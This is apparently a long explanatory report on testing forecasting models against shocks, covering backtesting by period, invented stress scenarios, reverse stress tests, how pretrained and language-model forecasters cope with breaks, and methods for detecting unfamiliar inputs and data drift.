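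Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024. He found that its accuracy had deteriorated sharply, but that other central banks had done about as badly, which suggests the shocks were more to blame than any fault peculiar to the Bank. He still criticised the Bank's out-of-date software and recommended that it publish alternative scenarios more often. The ECB published such scenarios again in 2026.

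### A tally of year-ahead outlooks

The EIA named the Hormuz risk but left it out of its numerical forecast. Many institutions do not name the decisive event at all, according to *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, a commentary in Fortune (Mouynes, 2026). Mouynes graded 135 year-ahead outlooks published over a decade by 15 institutions, including Goldman Sachs and the International Monetary Fund, and a second researcher scored them independently against the same public rubric. Only 16%, about 22 outlooks, named the event that went on to move markets, and three explained how it would affect an investor's portfolio.

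The second scorer and the public rubric make the count more credible than one person's impression. But all the outlooks for a given year are tested by the same surprise, just as the 5,000 stores were tested by one pandemic, so the effective sample is closer to ten than to 135. Someone also has to decide afterwards which event moved markets. Mouynes runs a geopolitical advisory firm and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

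The 16% figure also has no benchmark. An outlook that lists fifty risks will name the right one more often than an outlook that lists five, without being more useful. Mouynes makes a similar point about Jiang Xueqin, a lecturer who became famous for predicting the war and the closure of the strait, although most of his hundreds of other predictions are unresolved or wrong. Judged by the events it named, EIA's February outlook would probably count as a success for 2026, but anyone who budgeted for oil at $58 would have gained nothing from it.

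### Forecasting the wars themselves

A better forecast of the war would have helped everyone discussed in this section. Several research groups forecast armed conflict. The best-known project is probably VIEWS, which Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo run. Every month it forecasts how many people will die in fighting in each country, up to three years ahead.

Wars that are already under way are much easier to forecast than new ones. Suppose 30 of 200 countries are at war, and a year later three of them are at peace and three others have gone to war. A forecast that nothing will change is right for 194 countries, or 97%, but misses every new war. Now suppose a better system detects two of the three new wars but raises false alarms for 5% of the 167 countries that stay at peace, or about eight. Only two of its ten alarms are true. Overall accuracy doesn't show this weakness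 in predicting new wars, much as average scores didn't show the failure on Category 5 storms.

The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call predicting outbreaks of violence in countries with no recent conflict the hard problem of conflict prediction. They found that past violence strongly predicts renewed violence but helps little with first outbreaks, where changes in the topics newspapers cover add some information. Conflict prediction systems learn mostly from civil wars, so they are weak evidence about a war between the US and Iran.

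To avoid the error in its February oil forecast, EIA would have needed to foresee the attack, the closure and its length. Avoiding the July error required less foresight. Fighting had stopped only weeks earlier, and it most often returns to places where it was recent. EIA nevertheless assumed the agreement would hold in its central forecast of $74 a barrel for July to September, and the price averaged $96.

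## Testing a model against shocks before relying on it

In February 2026, EIA could have run its oil model with the Strait of Hormuz closed and published the result beside the $58 forecast. Anyone who runs a model can test it this way in advance. The natural order is to score the model on past breaks, run it on hypothetical ones, find the shock that would cause an unacceptable loss, and only then choose between models.

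### Backtesting by period

A backtest runs a model on past periods, using only the data available at the time. In a rolling-origin backtest, the analyst fits the model on records up to some date, forecasts the next day or quarter, moves the date forward and repeats. The statistician Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, advises organisations to do this on their own data rather than rely on a vendor's leaderboard.

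The backtest produces one error for each date, and averaging them all hides the breaks. Suppose the grid operator's backtest covers three ordinary years and a 60-day lockdown. The temperature rule misses by 0.6 GW on an average ordinary day and by 7.5 GW on a lockdown day, so the overall average is

(1,095 × 0.6 + 60 × 7.5) / 1,155 = 0.96 GW.

That is less than 2% of demand, which looks acceptable even though the model was useless for two months. Reporting 0.6 GW and 7.5 GW separately adds only one line.

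In *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models*, Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025) forecast New Zealand's annual growth one quarter ahead from 1999 to 2024, for GDP and three sectors, and reported the errors by period. They tested seven pretrained forecasters, which are large models trained on many time series and applied to new ones without retraining. They compared these with ARIMA, a standard statistical model that forecasts a series from its own past, and with a forecast that repeats the previous quarter's growth rate. The table shows the average error for the goods-producing industries, in percentage points of growth.

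| Period | Same as last quarter | ARIMA | Moirai Base (pretrained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | 1.19 | 1.13 | 0.30 |
| 2020–2022 | 11.13 | 8.73 | 2.73 |
| 2023–2024 | 1.71 | 4.71 | 0.57 |
| Whole test, 1999–2024 | 3.06 | 2.97 | 0.91 |

ARIMA was better than the naive forecast during the pandemic but nearly three times worse after it, probably because the pandemic quarters had distorted its fit. The two look equally good when compared only over the whole test.

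An analyst can also break down a model's test results by operating conditions. In *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested three pretrained forecasters on freeway speeds an hour ahead. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the average error was about 3 mph overall but 11 mph when traffic was moving between free flow and congestion. During those transitions, one model's 90% intervals contained only 55% of outcomes. Traffic at risk of breaking down either stays near 65 mph or drops to about 15 mph, but the models centred their intervals on the speeds in between, which seldom last.

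Wang and colleagues classified each hour as a transition after seeing the speeds, so their figures probably overstate the fault somewhat. Even sound prediction intervals miss more often among cases chosen for their surprising outcomes. The operator should therefore split the backtest by something known at the time, such as the date of the lockdown order or a forecast temperature below −3 °C, and not by how far demand fell, which would make any model look worse than it is.

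### Building invented shocks with a failure operator

Most organisations have only one or two breaks in their records, so they have to construct others to test a model. Common robustness tests add random noise to the data or delete random values. In *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026) argue that real failures, unlike these random changes, last for some time, affect several variables together and have a cause.

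One proposal is to build tests with a failure operator, a function φ(X; Θ) that alters an ordinary stretch of data X according to parameters Θ. Each test case records the altered inputs and outcomes, the function, its parameters and a severity level calculated from them. The tester can then identify the size of shock at which a model fails. The parameters should be quantities an expert would recognise, such as the size and length of a drop. They should also combine with one another, describe a cause, and make the test predictably harder as they increase.

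For case A, the failure operator subtracts d GW from each day's demand in the third year of records, for a chosen number of weeks from a chosen starting date, and leaves temperatures unchanged. The table shows three severities: a partial closure, the original lockdown and a near-total shutdown. The last column refers to the check that raises an alarm when an error exceeds 2.25 GW.

| Drop in demand (d) | Average miss of the temperature rule | Miss of the model with r = 0.6, from day two | Outcomes inside the rule's 95% interval | Chance of an alarm each day |
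|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 GW | 1.5 GW | 0.6 GW | 48% | 16% |
| 7.5 GW | 7.5 GW | 3 GW | 0% | 100% |
| 12 GW | 12 GW | 4.8 GW | 0% | 100% |

The two large drops cause the largest misses on any one day, but the operator finds out after a single bad forecast. The small drop halves the coverage, and the alarm takes about six days on average to go off. By then the misses add up to 9.4 GW-days, compared with 7.5 in the original lockdown. Testing only large shocks would not have revealed this weakness.

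Zhao and colleagues recommend varying the change in the world separately from the damage to the data, so that the tester can tell which one caused the error. Suppose the lockdown also delays the demand figures by two days, which would do little harm in an ordinary week. The model with r = 0.6 then has to forecast three days ahead of its latest figure, and its lasting error rises from 3 GW to 7.5 × (1 − 0.6³) = 5.9 GW.

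The invented shocks that move the data furthest may not be the ones that most harm a model's accuracy. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, tested two pretrained forecasters, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, on nine shifts in three sets of traffic data. They measured the size of each shift in three ways, including the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which one set of values must move to match the other. None of the measures reliably predicted the loss of accuracy. In the San Diego data, weekends were the smallest shift from the reference conditions, yet Chronos-2's error was 29% larger on weekends than on weekdays. Off-peak hours were the largest shift, yet Chronos-2's error fell by a third. Part of that fall reflects lighter traffic, since the model's percentage error rose by 63%.

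The explanation lies in how these models prepare their inputs. They subtract the average of the recent data, divide by its standard deviation, make a forecast and then reverse both steps. If f is the forecast and x the recent data, then

f(ax + b) = a f(x) + b

for any b and any positive a. When every recent value and the outcome are 7.5 GW lower, the forecast is also 7.5 GW lower and the error does not change, however large the measured shift. This protection takes time to develop. On the first day of a lockdown the recent data are all ordinary, and the model misses by the full 7.5 GW. The time since the shock began therefore matters as much as its size, and a tester should vary both.

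Zhao and colleagues ran no experiments, so their framework remains a proposal. They anticipate the objection that invented shocks oversimplify real ones, and reply that real failures are too scarce to test on because they break the systems involved. That is a good reason to test models on both invented and real shocks, especially since an invented shock covers only what its author thought of.

### A compound shock: Winter Storm Uri

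Zhao and colleagues' main example of a structured failure is Winter Storm Uri, which struck Texas in February 2021. Heating demand reached a record, the cold knocked out power generation, and sensors failed. The resulting blackout lasted days and affected millions of people. Demand models with small errors on held-out data had not been exposed to these problems together.

The grid operator could pass a separate test for each shock but fail when both happen together. Suppose the operator has 4 GW of spare capacity on top of the 77 GW forecast for −12 °C. If each degree below −5 °C adds 1.3 GW of demand instead of 1 GW, demand is 2.1 GW above the forecast. If frozen equipment takes out power stations, the operator loses 2.5 GW of supply. The spare capacity covers either shock alone, but together they require 4.6 GW, so the operator has to cut customers off.

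The same cold causes both problems, so multiplying their probabilities would understate the chance that they occur together. If each has a 10% chance on such a day, independence would make the chance of both 1%, but it could be as high as 10%.

In a backtest on Uri, recorded demand during the blackout is only the power that the grid delivered, which was less than people wanted. The analyst has to estimate what demand would have been without the blackout. The model also must not have been trained on the storm. The training years of the Texas grid study described earlier include Uri, so the analyst has to refit its model on the years before to see how it would have performed in February 2021.

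A perfect demand forecast would not have kept the power stations running, so the operator has to test both the forecast and the decision that depends on it, which here is how much capacity to have ready.

### Working backwards from an unacceptable loss

The tests described so far start from a shock and calculate the damage. A reverse stress test, which bank supervisors use, starts from damage the organisation could not accept and looks for the shocks that would cause it.

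For the grid operator, the unacceptable result is running out of power at −12 °C. Let b be the extra demand in GW for each degree below −5 °C, and G the capacity of the power stations that fail. Demand exceeds the forecast by 7 × (b − 1), since −12 is seven degrees below −5. The 4 GW reserve is used up when

7 × (b − 1) + G = 4.

| Extra demand per degree (b) | Power station failures that use up the reserve (G) |
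|---|---|
| 1.0 GW | 4.0 GW |
| 1.2 GW | 2.6 GW |
| 1.4 GW | 1.2 GW |
| 1.57 GW | none |

The operator asks people who know heaters and power stations whether they can rule out each of these combinations. If nobody can rule out b = 1.4 together with 3 GW of failures, the reserve should be 5.8 GW. This method is especially useful when the record gives little information about probability, because nobody has to estimate how often −12 °C occurs. The operator can also reuse the combinations as scenarios in a crisis.

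The method also works on someone else's forecast. Suppose an airline could not survive a year in which oil averaged $100 a barrel, and the EIA forecasts $58. The price would have to rise by 72%. At the World Bank's rate of an 11% price rise for each 1% of lost output, losing about 6.6% of world supply would be enough. The Strait of Hormuz carried about three times that amount, so the airline fails if a third of the strait's oil is lost for a year, or all of it for four months. This arithmetic is rough, partly because producers can send some oil by other routes, but it gives the airline a much more useful warning than the $58 forecast does.

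A reverse stress test covers only the variables in its formula. An operator who left out power station failures would conclude that the grid is safe until b reaches 1.57, even just before a storm like Uri.

### Whether pretrained forecasters cope better

Once the tests are built, the operator can run several candidate models through them. Developers often present pretrained forecasters as a general replacement for models fitted to one organisation's data. The published evidence suggests that the best of them adjust quickly once a shock is in the recent data, but it doesn't show that they foresee one.

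Much of that evidence comes from data the models may have seen in training. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) found that, of 401 datasets researchers had used to evaluate 22 pretrained forecasters, only about 6% had never appeared in any model's training data. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) reports that the same audit found that an overlap of only 0.1% can change a model's average percentage error by 8 to 29 points. Hyndman points out that even if a model never trained on a particular series, it may have trained on others that the same shock hit. A model trained on any records of 2020 has already been exposed to the effects of a lockdown, so testing it on 2020 shows little about how it would have handled the first one.

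The pretrained models in the New Zealand study may have trained on the test series, as Jetwiriyanon and colleagues acknowledge. Two of the three model families, Chronos and Moirai, appeared in 2024, after the pandemic quarters. Even without leakage, the study gives little evidence that the models are resilient. In the goods-producing industries, Moirai Base's error was about a quarter of the naive forecast's both before and during the pandemic, so both errors grew ninefold. During the pandemic, none of the seven pretrained models beat the naive forecast by a statistically significant margin in any of the four series, though twelve quarters are too few to detect any but a large difference.

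The abstract of that study reports that pretrained models recover their accuracy faster than classical ones, but the discussion section reports that they lag more after a shock. The results table shows that recovery varied by model. In 2023 and 2024, Moirai Base had a third of the error of a naive forecast in the goods-producing industries, while TimeGPT had more than twice the naive error. A summary that repeated only the abstract would mislead a buyer, so it is worth reading the tables in the original paper. Hyndman suggests asking which statistical methods a paper used for comparison and how carefully they were tuned, because weak comparisons are common in this literature.

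Testing on recent data is one way to avoid leakage. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, tested thirteen forecasters on seven groups of observations from 2026. Pretrained models were the most accurate in five groups. On exchange rates, no method did detectably better than a naive forecast. On Danish electricity data, the group closest to the grid operator's problem, the most accurate was Theta, a classical method that combines a trend line with exponential smoothing. The best pretrained model's average error was about 11% larger, though with only 46 series the difference may be due to chance. The pretrained models' 80% intervals contained only 62% to 69% of the electricity outcomes, against 86% for Theta. An operator who sizes reserves from the intervals would therefore do better with Theta.

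One of the models that Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested, TimesFM-3, does not predate the test data, although they say all their models do. Google released it on 31 August 2026, according to Ebrahim and colleagues. The dated parts of its training data end in 2023, so leakage is unlikely, and the other pretrained models still lead in the same five groups. A more lasting problem is that a model may have trained on the same type of data, an advantage that newer test dates do not remove. The largest gain, 28% over the best classical method, was on weekly visits to Wikipedia pages, and Wikipedia visits make up most of the training data of the TimesFM family.

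Ebrahim and colleagues avoided leakage by generating 7,200 artificial series, which no model could have seen. In one of their nine types of series, the level jumps by ten standard deviations of the noise, the same relative size as the drop in case A. They put the jump 70% of the way through the history, because no method can forecast a jump that has not happened yet. With between 7 and 60 observations after the jump, TimesFM-3 was slightly more accurate than the classical methods. Its 80% intervals contained 83% to 89% of outcomes, while the classical ones contained at least 97% and were about twice as wide, because the jump had inflated the classical methods' estimate of ordinary variation.

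TimesFM-3's advantage was its consistency. Across 36 combinations of series type and length, its error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method, while every classical method had at least 2.2 times the best method's error on at least one combination. The four other pretrained models in the study were less consistent. Automatic ARIMA was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on one type of seasonal series when it had at least four cycles to learn from, as a utility usually does.

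Pretrained models can run faster than some statistical models, so computing time is a weaker argument against them than it may seem. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that an automatic ARIMA search took a median of 3.8 seconds per series, while the pretrained models and Theta, a statistical method, took less than a tenth of a second. Hyndman describes well-built statistical models as needing little computation, and also as transparent and easy to explain.

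### Whether more capable language models cope better

General-purpose language models can also forecast a series when given its numbers as text. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested whether more capable models do this better when growth might suddenly stop. They ranked 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, by an index that combines scores on standard AI benchmarks, then calculated the rank correlation between capability and forecasting accuracy. A negative correlation would mean that the more capable models forecast worse.

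The main test uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game about building empires. The researchers stop a game between computer players at a chosen turn and give a language model a written report on the state of the world. The model then forecasts quantities such as a civilisation's treasury or territory at seven horizons, giving the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles for each. The games are new, so their outcomes cannot have leaked into the model's training data. At the shortest horizon, the rank correlation between model capability and forecast accuracy was +0.67, meaning that more capable models forecast better. At the longest it was −0.42, with a 95% range of −0.72 to −0.02, meaning that more capable models forecast worse. McKenzie and other researchers had earlier named this pattern inverse scaling.

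The scoring rule is essential to the result. Merrill and colleagues used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz.

Here y is the outcome, F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. For a given z, the squared term is the Brier score for whether the outcome is at most z. CRPS adds up these scores over all values of z. When the forecast is a single number, CRPS equals the absolute error, which was 7.5 GW on the first day of lockdown.

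The pinball loss scores one percentile at a time, so it can show which part of a forecast caused the loss. If q is the forecast of the 90th percentile, the loss is 0.9 × (y − q) when the outcome y is above q and 0.1 × (q − y) when it is below. Setting the 90th percentile too low gives nine times the loss of setting it too high by the same amount. If a cautious model puts the 90th percentile of an epidemic at 3,000 cases and a bold one puts it at 50,000, the bold model has the lower loss whenever there are more than 7,700 cases.

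| Outcome | Loss of the cautious model | Loss of the bold model |
|---|---|---|
| The epidemic breaks at 1,000 cases | 200 | 4,900 |
| It grows to 40,000 cases | 33,300 | 1,000 |

The bold model is better on average if more than about one epidemic in eight grows that large. The two models might give the same probability of more than 2,000 cases, and so get the same Brier score on that question.

In the strategy games, more capable models followed growth more closely and raised their 90th-percentile forecasts with it, so they scored badly when the growth stopped. On the quantities most prone to collapse, the correlation between capability and the accuracy of the 90th percentile fell from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest, while the correlation for the 10th percentile hardly changed. On yes-or-no questions about the same games, scored with the Brier score, more capable models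 did better (correlation +0.45). AI systems that match professional forecasters on questions about the news could therefore still set the upper percentile too high for a quantity that stops growing.

To isolate the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics with the SIR model. Each language model received 60 days of rising case numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. Later in each series, an intervention cut transmission and cases fell. More capable models did worse, with a correlation of −0.62. In a control, the series grew in a straight line and then dropped in the same way, and more capable models did better (+0.61). They also did better when the drop was permanent (+0.70). The reversal, in which more capable models do worse, therefore requires both accelerating growth and a break. An appendix describes the straight-line control as showing no relation, which contradicts the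 +0.61, but either way more capable models did not do worse in the control.

The simulation is a harsh test of boldness because every epidemic in it collapses. For a fairer test, Merrill and colleagues used 1,339 measles seasons in US states and territories from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine. They included every season with adequate records, regardless of severity. The models received twelve weeks of cases, starting from the late-summer low. The correlation was +0.64 two weeks ahead, crossed zero at about eight weeks, and was −0.42 at 16 weeks and −0.41 at 20. It was also negative for COVID-19 (−0.54), US house prices before the crash (−0.67) and hyperinflation (−0.59), but Merrill and colleagues had chosen those cases because a break had occurred. The correlation did not reverse for influenza, which rises less steeply.

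Capable models differ from weaker ones in many ways, so the researchers also compared two sizes of one model, Llama 3.1, each with and without the final training that turns a raw model into an assistant. On simulated epidemics, this training made the error at least ten times as large in 41% of series for the smaller size and 63% for the larger. It never did so on straight-line series at the longest forecast horizon.

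These results have several limits:

- Most of the tests outside the game gave the models unlabelled numbers, which few real users would do. Naming the country and the starting date changed the COVID-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. The models may have been remembering the pandemic more than forecasting it. Yet naming the episode did not help with hyperinflation, although models asked directly about those episodes identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases.
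- Outside the game, the researchers set the models to reason as little as possible. This probably does not explain the reversal. In the game it was somewhat stronger among the 11 models that reasoned at length (−0.56), and longer reasoning by three leading models barely changed the measles results at long horizons.
- A rank correlation shows the order of the models and not how much worse one is than another. The panel also ends with models from early 2026.

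The paper's subtitle says that more capable models forecast worse "when it matters most", which is debatable for measles. In forecasts made sixteen weeks ahead, only 21% of outcomes fell below the models' 90th percentile, when about 90% should have fallen below it. The forecasts were generally far too low, but the more capable models' forecasts were closer to the outcomes. A hospital that worries more about running out of beds than about having empty ones might reasonably prefer a more capable model despite its worse score.

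### Choosing a model for each set of conditions

The best model in ordinary times may not be the best after a break. Bishi and colleagues found that Chronos-2 ranked second of six models on San Diego weekdays but fifth on weekends, when a simple historical average beat both pretrained models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM. They then tried using Chronos-2 on weekdays and the historical average on weekends. On weekends, this rule's average error was 21.6 vehicles per 15 minutes, against 26.1 for Chronos-2 and 23.8 for TimesFM. It also beat both over the whole period.

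That rule works because the grid operator knows from the calendar which conditions will apply, and from past weekends which model suits them. The grid operator will know the date of a lockdown order but has no earlier lockdown to learn from. The failure operator can supply practice data instead. In the 7.5 GW test, "same as yesterday" does best from the second day if the temperature holds steady. After an overnight drop of five degrees, the model with r = 0.6 does better if it also tracks temperature.

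## Detecting inputs unlike anything in the training data

A check on the inputs can warn before the outcome is known, as in the cold snap. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* describes all such detectors as a score s(x), which measures how strange a case x is, and a chosen threshold λ. The detector raises an alarm when s(x) reaches λ. According to the tutorial, a detector should work with a trained model without retraining it or reducing its accuracy on ordinary cases.

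A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar cases but causes more false alarms. Researchers therefore often compare detectors by AUROC, which summarizes performance across all thresholds. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50%.

### Checking one case at a time

The operator's temperature check is a range check. It catches case B, but with several inputs it misses unusual combinations of values that are each within range. Suppose the operator adds yesterday's temperature to the model because buildings take time to cool. A day at 4 °C after a day at 20 °C passes the check on both inputs, even if the records contain no such overnight drop.

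The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how inputs vary together:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

μ holds the average of each input, and Σ, the covariance matrix, measures how much each input varies and how closely the inputs move together. With a single input, D is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the operator's temperatures average 12 °C with a standard deviation of 8 °C, D is 3 at −12 °C and 2.25 at 30 °C, the most extreme recorded day. If the inputs are yesterday's and today's temperatures, with a correlation of 0.95, D is 1.0 for two days at 20 °C but 6.3 for a drop from 20 to 4 °C, although each temperature is only one standard deviation from the average.

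This distance treats the past data as a single cloud around one centre. If the records held only summers and winters, a spring day would lie near the average, so its distance would be close to zero even though no recorded day resembled it.

Nearest-neighbour distance avoids that problem by measuring how far a new case is from the closest past case. In case B the closest training day is 7 degrees away, while a day at 10 °C has a match within a tenth of a degree. The method detects cases that fall in gaps inside the training range as well as cases beyond it. However, one faulty thermometer reading of −12 °C in the records would make a real day at −12 °C look familiar, so analysts often use the distance to the fifth or tenth closest case instead.

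These simple methods remain competitive on tabular data. *In-Context Density Estimation for Tabular Data* (2026) compared 26 methods on ADBench, a collection of datasets for testing anomaly detectors. A new pretrained model came third, with an average AUROC of 88.3%. A Gaussian mixture, which extends Mahalanobis distance to data with several clusters, reached 87.9%, and nearest-neighbour distance reached 87.1%. Every method had a reference set free of anomalies, which favours simple methods, but real records are seldom that clean.

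### The area of applicability

An operator who measures a distance of 7 degrees also needs to know what distance should cause concern. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, derive that threshold from the model's own test. They study environmental mapping, where researchers may train a model on samples from a few places and then predict for a whole continent. They define the area of applicability as the region where the error measured in testing still holds on average. Their method has five steps.

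1. Divide each input by its standard deviation, so that units stop mattering.
2. Multiply each input by its importance to the model, for example the rise in error when an analyst shuffles that input's values.
3. Find the distance from the new case to the nearest training case and divide it by the average distance between training cases. The result is the dissimilarity index.
4. Calculate the same index for every training case. Cross-validation splits the records into parts and tests the model on each part in turn, so the neighbour must come from a different part.
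5. Set the threshold from those training values. The 2020 preprint uses their 95th percentile. According to *waywiser* (2023), a software package, the published version uses the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

The operator's formula has a single input, so the first two steps cancel out. Two randomly chosen days in the records differ by about 9 °C on average, so case B, which is 7 °C from the nearest training day, has an index of 7/9 = 0.78. Almost every training day is within a tenth of a degree of another, which gives it an index of about 0.01. Case B is far outside the area, but so is a day at −6 °C, where the formula would very probably still work.

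Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated prediction tasks across Europe, using random forests and 19 climate variables. They invented the quantity to predict, so they knew its true value everywhere. Inside the area, the prediction error matched the cross-validation error almost exactly on average. In one example with 50 sampling points, the cross-validation error was 0.08, while the actual error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it.

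The area depends on how the analyst tested the model. In a second example, the training points came in 50 tight clusters. Random cross-validation gave an error of 0.021, because nearly every test point had a close neighbour in the training part. Leaving out whole clusters gave an error of 0.039 and a larger area. The actual errors within the two areas were close to these estimates, at 0.024 and 0.043 respectively. An optimistic test error therefore applies to fewer cases.

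The method marks where the error is unknown, which is not always where it is large. The simulations also overstate its performance, because the inputs determined the outcome almost completely, and Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker link in harder tasks. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes software that implements the method and also counts the training points within the threshold, which distinguishes a case with hundreds of close neighbours from a case with one.

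Weighting features by importance makes the index miss shocks in features that never varied in the training data. For example, a lockdown column that is 0 on every past day has zero importance, because shuffling it changes nothing. The index would therefore ignore the 1 on the first day of lockdown, though a simple range check would catch it.

### Comparing batches of cases

A shift can also consist of ordinary cases in unusual proportions. To detect this kind of shift, an analyst compares a batch of new cases with a reference set of old ones.

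Banks have long used the population stability index (PSI) to check whether loan applicants still resemble those on whom they built their scoring model. The analyst divides an input into bins and compares the old share p of cases in each bin with the new share q:

PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q/p).

Suppose the operator's reference days are 25% cold, 50% mild and 25% warm, and the latest batch is 50% cold, 40% mild and 10% warm.

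| Bin | Old share | New share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 25% | 50% | 0.25 × ln 2 = 0.173 |
| Mild | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln 0.8 = 0.022 |
| Warm | 25% | 10% | −0.15 × ln 0.4 = 0.137 |

The index totals 0.33, above the customary alarm level of 0.25, although the formula handles cold days well. The index also misses changes within a bin, because days at −12 °C and −1 °C both count as cold.

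*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes another objection, that a fixed alarm level ignores batch size and the number of bins. With a large reference set and no change in the data, chance alone produces an average PSI of about (number of bins − 1) divided by the batch size. With ten bins, that is 0.18 for a batch of 50 and 0.045 for a batch of 200.

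The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test (KS test) needs no bins. For every value z, it takes the share of old cases at or below z and the share of new cases at or below z, and it uses the largest gap between them:

Z = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|.

In the example, the gap is 25 percentage points at the boundary between cold and mild. When a batch is compared with three years of days at the 5% level, the test raises an alarm at a gap of about 25 points for a batch of 30 days and 14 points for a batch of 100. The test detects changes in the middle of the distribution well but is poor at the extremes, so a single day at −12 °C in a batch of 30 produces a gap of only 3 points.

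The KS test examines one input at a time, so it cannot detect that two inputs have stopped moving together. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the inputs at once. It needs a measure of similarity between two cases, usually k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|²/σ), which is 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 for distant ones. Then

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new).

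If the two sets come from the same distribution, the terms roughly cancel. To judge whether a value is large, the analyst shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a larger value. The calculation compares every pair of cases, so computing time grows with the square of the number of cases. The test also loses power when there are many input variables.

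A fourth approach trains a classifier to tell old cases from new. The analyst mixes equal numbers of both, trains the classifier on half of the mixture and measures its accuracy on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess, and it would get 59 or more of 100 held-out cases right less than 5% of the time. The classifier also identifies the new cases that look least like the old ones, which helps an expert work out what has changed. The analyst has to remove the date and anything else that always increases, or the classifier will always separate old from new perfectly.

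### Testing many inputs every day

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm on one unchanged batch in twenty. With 20 inputs and independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Readings from 20 weather stations in one region rise and fall together, so the real chance of a false alarm on a given day would be between 5% and 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each input is tested at the 0.25% level. This limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% a day, or about 18 days a year, but it also makes the tests less sensitive. With 100 new cases, the gap needed for the KS test to raise an alarm grows from 14 to 19 percentage points.

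In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) counted false alarms over 30 simulated days on census data with 14 inputs and no real change. PSI, with ten bins and an alarm level of 0.2, raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50, on 29 days with batches of 100, and on fewer than two days with batches of 200. The KS test raised an alarm on less than one day in 30 at every batch size, whereas 14 independent tests at the 5% level would be expected to raise one on 15 days. Adding an explicit Bonferroni correction left the KS count unchanged, so the software was probably already correcting for multiple tests.

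Singh then shifted one input, age, by up to 20 years. The KS test detected the largest shift on up to 90% of days, the classifier trained to tell old data from new on up to 46%, and MMD with its default settings almost never. MMD averages over all fourteen inputs, so it can easily miss a change in one of them.

### How well the batch tests detect harmful shifts

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is the standard early comparison of methods for detecting shifts in data. The paper tested them on images of handwritten digits and small photographs altered in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating pictures or removing most examples of one digit. The table gives the share of shifts that each of three approaches detected, by number of new images.

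| Test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on an image classifier's outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on compressed images | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Old-versus-new classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method used an image classifier trained for another purpose and tested whether the probabilities it assigned to each category had changed. The separate KS tests did about as well as MMD overall, despite the Bonferroni correction. The tests detected large shifts more than half the time with about 20 images, but needed 10,000 to do the same for small shifts.

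The tests also detected harmless shifts. One alarm came from the original split of the digit images into training and test sets, because people had drawn the sixes slightly differently in the two sets. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. An expert labels the few cases that the old-versus-new classifier most confidently classifies as new, and the analyst checks the model's answers against those labels.

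*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) built its benchmark around the distinction between harmful and harmless shifts. It used TabPFN and TabICL, pretrained models that classify the rows of a table without retraining, on 14 datasets with a known shift. Seven shifts counted as harmful because accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, and the other seven counted as harmless. Each detector received batches of 128 cases and a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms on unchanged data. The figures below are averages over the seven datasets in each group.

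| Detector | Alarms on harmful shifts | No alarm on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 64% | 13% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 86% | 14% |
| MMD | 94% | 17% |
| Tests on the model's outputs | 88% | 47% |
| Model's confidence in its top answer | 95% | 45% |
| CALD, with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD, with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and nearest-neighbour distance detect most harmful shifts largely because they raise an alarm at almost any shift. Detectors that use the model's outputs raise fewer false alarms when a shift is harmless, probably because a change in an input that the model ignores doesn't affect its outputs.

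The new method, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on the new batch while still answering correctly on familiar cases with known outcomes. These two aims conflict less when the batch is unfamiliar, which leaves a lower error on the known cases, so an unusually low error triggers the alarm. CALD performs only slightly better than using the model's confidence alone, and Nguyen and colleagues chose one of its settings for each dataset using shifted data, which a user would not have. They report that a fixed setting gives similar results on average.

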